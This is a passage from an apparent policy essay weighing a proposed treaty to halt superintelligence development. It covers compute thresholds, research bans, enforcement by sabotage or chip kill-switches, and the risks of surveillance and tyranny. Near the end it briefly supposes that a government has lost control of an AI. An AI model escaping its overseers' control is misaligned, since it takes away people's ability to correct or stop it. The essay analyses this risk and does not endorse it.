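The treaty limits training operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. But as methods improve, developers can make a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin. If training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, 500 times the limit, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year, developers could train one within the limit in less than six years. A single discovery can use up much of the margin at once. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

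The coalition could lower its limits at the same pace, but the limits would soon affect ordinary users. The most computing power anyone could own without monitoring would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to a fifth of one H100 after four, roughly the power of a high-end gaming card from 2025. If the threshold for approval fell equally fast, a student who wanted to train a model for a day and a half on one H100 would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

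Scher and colleagues propose slowing the improvement of AI methods. Article VIII of their proposed agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train it across many small sites, or make AI chips more efficient. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Under Article IX, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

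Even a ban that some researchers evaded could help. If it slowed progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, the 500-fold margin would last about 15 years. A long ban might also let unwritten skills fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected would happen among nuclear weapons designers. But millions of people have at least basic AI skills, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be hard to catch. The ban would also stop work that might make AI safer or more useful, because officials can't always tell in advance what a new method will do.

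### Repeated force or an agreement

The draft treaty still relies on force as a last resort. Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions. An attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This is close to the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME*, but adds rules for reviewing the attack afterward.

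A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to race would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's declared chips in one act, without missiles. But the switches wouldn't work on undeclared chips, and a hacker who gained control of the switches might do the same damage.

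Without an agreement, a state could keep attacking whatever its rival rebuilt, and it wouldn't need the rival's consent or a large inspectorate. In the strike model, repeated attacks delay AI much longer than a single one, but they amount to a long war. An agreement would also burden its members, who would have to pay inspectors, admit foreigners to sensitive sites and give up more powerful AI. Those burdens would be easier to plan for than a war's, and members would keep some benefits of AI.

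The treaty would also give governments more information than attacks do. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 attacks, whereas treaty members would update their lists of chips every 90 days and offer asylum to people who report cheating. A government that shares information only under threat of bombing has more reason to lie. Abecassis, in MIRI's analysis of MAIM, says that other states would have to examine such information very carefully before trusting it.

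Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states rely on threats of sabotage, and low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and they strongly favor the halt. The biggest problem with the halt is getting it started, because neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such limits. Inspectors got years of access in Iraq against the government's wishes, but only after Iraq had lost a war, and nobody could impose those terms on a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

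### The case for permanent control, and against it

Philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for even broader powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn that can't be put back. Most have been helpful or mixed, but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used it, and police who acted only after a crime would have been too late.

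Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at preventing crimes in advance and at governing itself globally. He doesn't claim that this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He imagines an extreme form of prevention in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for signs of trouble. He also accepts that such powers of surveillance and global government could lead to lasting tyranny.

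Monitoring under the draft treaty is much less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom describes, because it covers large groups of chips and a limited number of researchers. If the research ban failed and home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, governments might have to choose between surveillance closer to Bostrom's and letting the capability return.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes Bostrom's wider views, cites the surveillance proposal as an example of what people can justify once they put humanity's distant future above everything else. Economist Bryan Caplan had raised a related objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), arguing that a world government set up to prevent catastrophes could turn totalitarian and last a very long time, because its people would have no free countries to compare their own with. He guessed that a totalitarian world government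 had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. The number is speculative, but anyone who takes small chances of extinction into account should do the same for permanent tyranny.

Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead would concentrate power even more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to someone who thinks it is far off, because the treaty would create new powers now to prevent a distant danger. Even Barnett and Scher give the halt they prefer a medium risk of locking the world into a bad form of government.

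People would also lose any benefits more advanced AI could have brought, including medicines developed in time to help some patients. Exemptions for medical and other specialized AI would reduce that loss, but wouldn't help where progress depends on better general-purpose models.

Long-lasting controls also have more chances to fail. If a regime had a hypothetical 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 82% chance of surviving for ten years but only a 36% chance of surviving for fifty. The chance that someone abuses it accumulates in the same way.

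### Is borrowed time worth having?

A delay could be valuable even if permanent control is impossible or undesirable. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, though it might not be enough. In that time, developers could study how to make AI systems trustworthy, software companies could repair flaws before a stronger AI found them, and governments could negotiate. The modeled delay from a strike is one to five years, similar to the estimated time needed to develop cheat-resistant chips.

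Suppose, using made-up numbers, that building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A three-year delay would lower the risk to 7.3%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points. If the attack that caused the delay also disrupted research so badly that each year removed only a twentieth, the risk would fall to 8.6%, a gain of about 1.4 points. The attack would then do more harm than good if its chance of starting an equally terrible war exceeded about 1.4%.

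An attack would probably make the time it gains less useful for safety research. Safety researchers need chips and capable models for their experiments, and some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research, which would take even more chips. Destroying a laboratory's data center would stop that work along with the dangerous project. The attacked country might also give its remaining chips to a secret military program that outside researchers couldn't monitor.

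Defenses against AI could suffer too, because a frightened government may spend its money on bunkers and missiles instead of repairing the software in its hospitals and power stations. It would also have less reason to trust an offer to negotiate from the country that had just bombed it.

A dangerous confrontation can still lead to an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But neither had bombed the other's territory, and both had seen how close they had come to war.

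The delay would probably be most useful if the target's government also wanted the project stopped, for instance because it had lost control of the AI. The two governments could then work together to shut down the remaining copies, and the target might welcome inspectors. If the target still wanted the AI, it would have reason to spend the same months hiding chips.
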